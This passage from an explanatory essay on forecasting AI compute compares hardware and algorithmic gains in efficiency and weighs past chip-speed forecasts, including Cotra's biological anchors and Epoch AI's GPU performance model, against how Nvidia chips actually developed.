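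An average share is misleading, though, because nearly all of that growth came with the move to Blackwell, and the measure leaves out gains from narrower number formats. A service that moved to new chips and from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could have cut its costs fourfold in one year, which is about half of a 13-fold fall on a log scale. This assumes that memory bandwidth and prices kept up, which they often don't. In a year without a new chip generation, hardware's share would have been close to zero.

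Algorithmic progress has been faster than hardware progress and at least as important for training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same result takes a sixth as much compute as a year before. Multiplied by the fivefold yearly growth in compute, this gives 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.41-fold yearly gain in chip speed is about a tenth of that growth. A 15-fold hardware jump would equal less than ten months of it.

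Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, released a year earlier.

Kaplan's evidence includes a comparison with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost equal losses but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137.

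Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. This training also uses compute, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it, so equal losses don't prove that the later models gained nothing from hardware. The figures on total operations are stronger evidence. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, the fivefold growth rate may be as well. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

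### Two hardware forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is probably the most influential forecast to depend on hardware prices. It estimated how much compute it might take to train a system that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford that much. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and level off by the end of the century. The forecast didn't give dates for new kinds of chip.

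Cotra's assumed rate implies a threefold gain from 2020 to 2024. Based on approximate prices from The Next Platform and others, FP16 speed per dollar rose 2.7-fold between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024. Developers who also moved from FP16 to FP8 saw a 5.4-fold gain. Cotra's assumption was therefore slightly too high for developers who stayed with FP16 and much too low for those who could use FP8.

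In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI built a model based more on the chips' physical features. They fitted it to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in FP32 speed. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, so the model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second.

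It is too early to judge the forecast's date. Nvidia rates Rubin at 130 trillion operations per second in FP32, just inside the predicted range, though it combines two large chips. For neural networks, the limit was already out of date in the year the forecast appeared, when the H100's tensor cores reached 989 trillion in FP16 and nearly 2,000 trillion in FP8. Rubin's reach 35,000 trillion in FP4. The model could be right about transistors and ordinary cores and still be wrong by a factor of 35 or more about the operations that AI developers use. In an online discussion of the model, one of its makers was very unsure how much more specialised AI hardware could gain and could imagine both very high and very low figures.

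Some forecasts extrapolate the compute used in whole training runs without modeling the chips separately. Epoch AI tested this method on past data. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and growth of 4-fold a year would have predicted 4 × 10²⁵ for the largest model of December 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. But a forecaster in 2020 wouldn't have known to use 4, because the data available then gave annual growth rates from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold, depending on which models were included. The resulting predictions ran from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, a more than tenfold range that includes the Gemini Ultra estimate.

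### Averaging past jumps or leaving them out

The case for a smooth extrapolation is that hardware jumps keep happening. Nvidia's GPUs gained High Bandwidth Memory in 2016, tensor cores in 2017, FP8 in 2022, and FP4 and paired chips in 2024. Nobody extrapolating from ordinary cores would have predicted these, and each looked like an exception at the time. If similar jumps happen in the next decade, a forecast that leaves them out will be too low.

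The argument against including the largest hardware jumps in forecasts is that they removed particular kinds of waste, and little of that waste is left. A forecast that includes them assumes that engineers will find new gains of the same size in time.

Nvidia's GPUs offer one example in favor of each side. From 2008 to 2016, peak speed grew by about 44% a year. Projecting that rate forward from 2016 would have missed tensor cores and predicted roughly an eighth of the 16-bit speed that GPUs had in 2025. Drawing a line from 2008 to the first tensor-core GPU in 2017 would have given a growth rate of 80% a year and a forecast about six times too high. A forecast made in 2017 that left the jump out of the growth rate and kept to 44% would have been almost exactly right. Growth since 2017 still includes gains from pairing two chips and from various smaller improvements, so leaving out one large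 jump isn't the same as assuming that nothing new will happen.

There have been too few large jumps to estimate their frequency reliably. Suppose there have been two tenfold jumps in 18 years, with growth of 44% a year in between, and that new ones arrive at random at the same rate. Average growth over the 18 years is then 86% a year, which would raise speed 22-fold in five years. But there is a 57% chance of no jump in those five years, in which case speed rises only about sixfold. With one jump, it rises 62-fold. A forecast based on the average is therefore nearly four times too high if no jump comes and nearly three times too low if one does. Over several decades these errors would partly cancel, as long as there was still inefficiency to remove.

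Forecasts of total compute for the next few years may not have to include a hardware jump. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends current trends to 2030 and projects a machine with two million chips that costs $200 billion, draws 9 gigawatts and does 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. That is 10,000 trillion operations per second per chip, 2.5 times Rubin's BF16 rating, so chips would have to improve by only about 26% a year from 2026. The $200 billion would be harder to reach. In 2018, Carey took that amount as the most the US government could spend on a single experiment.
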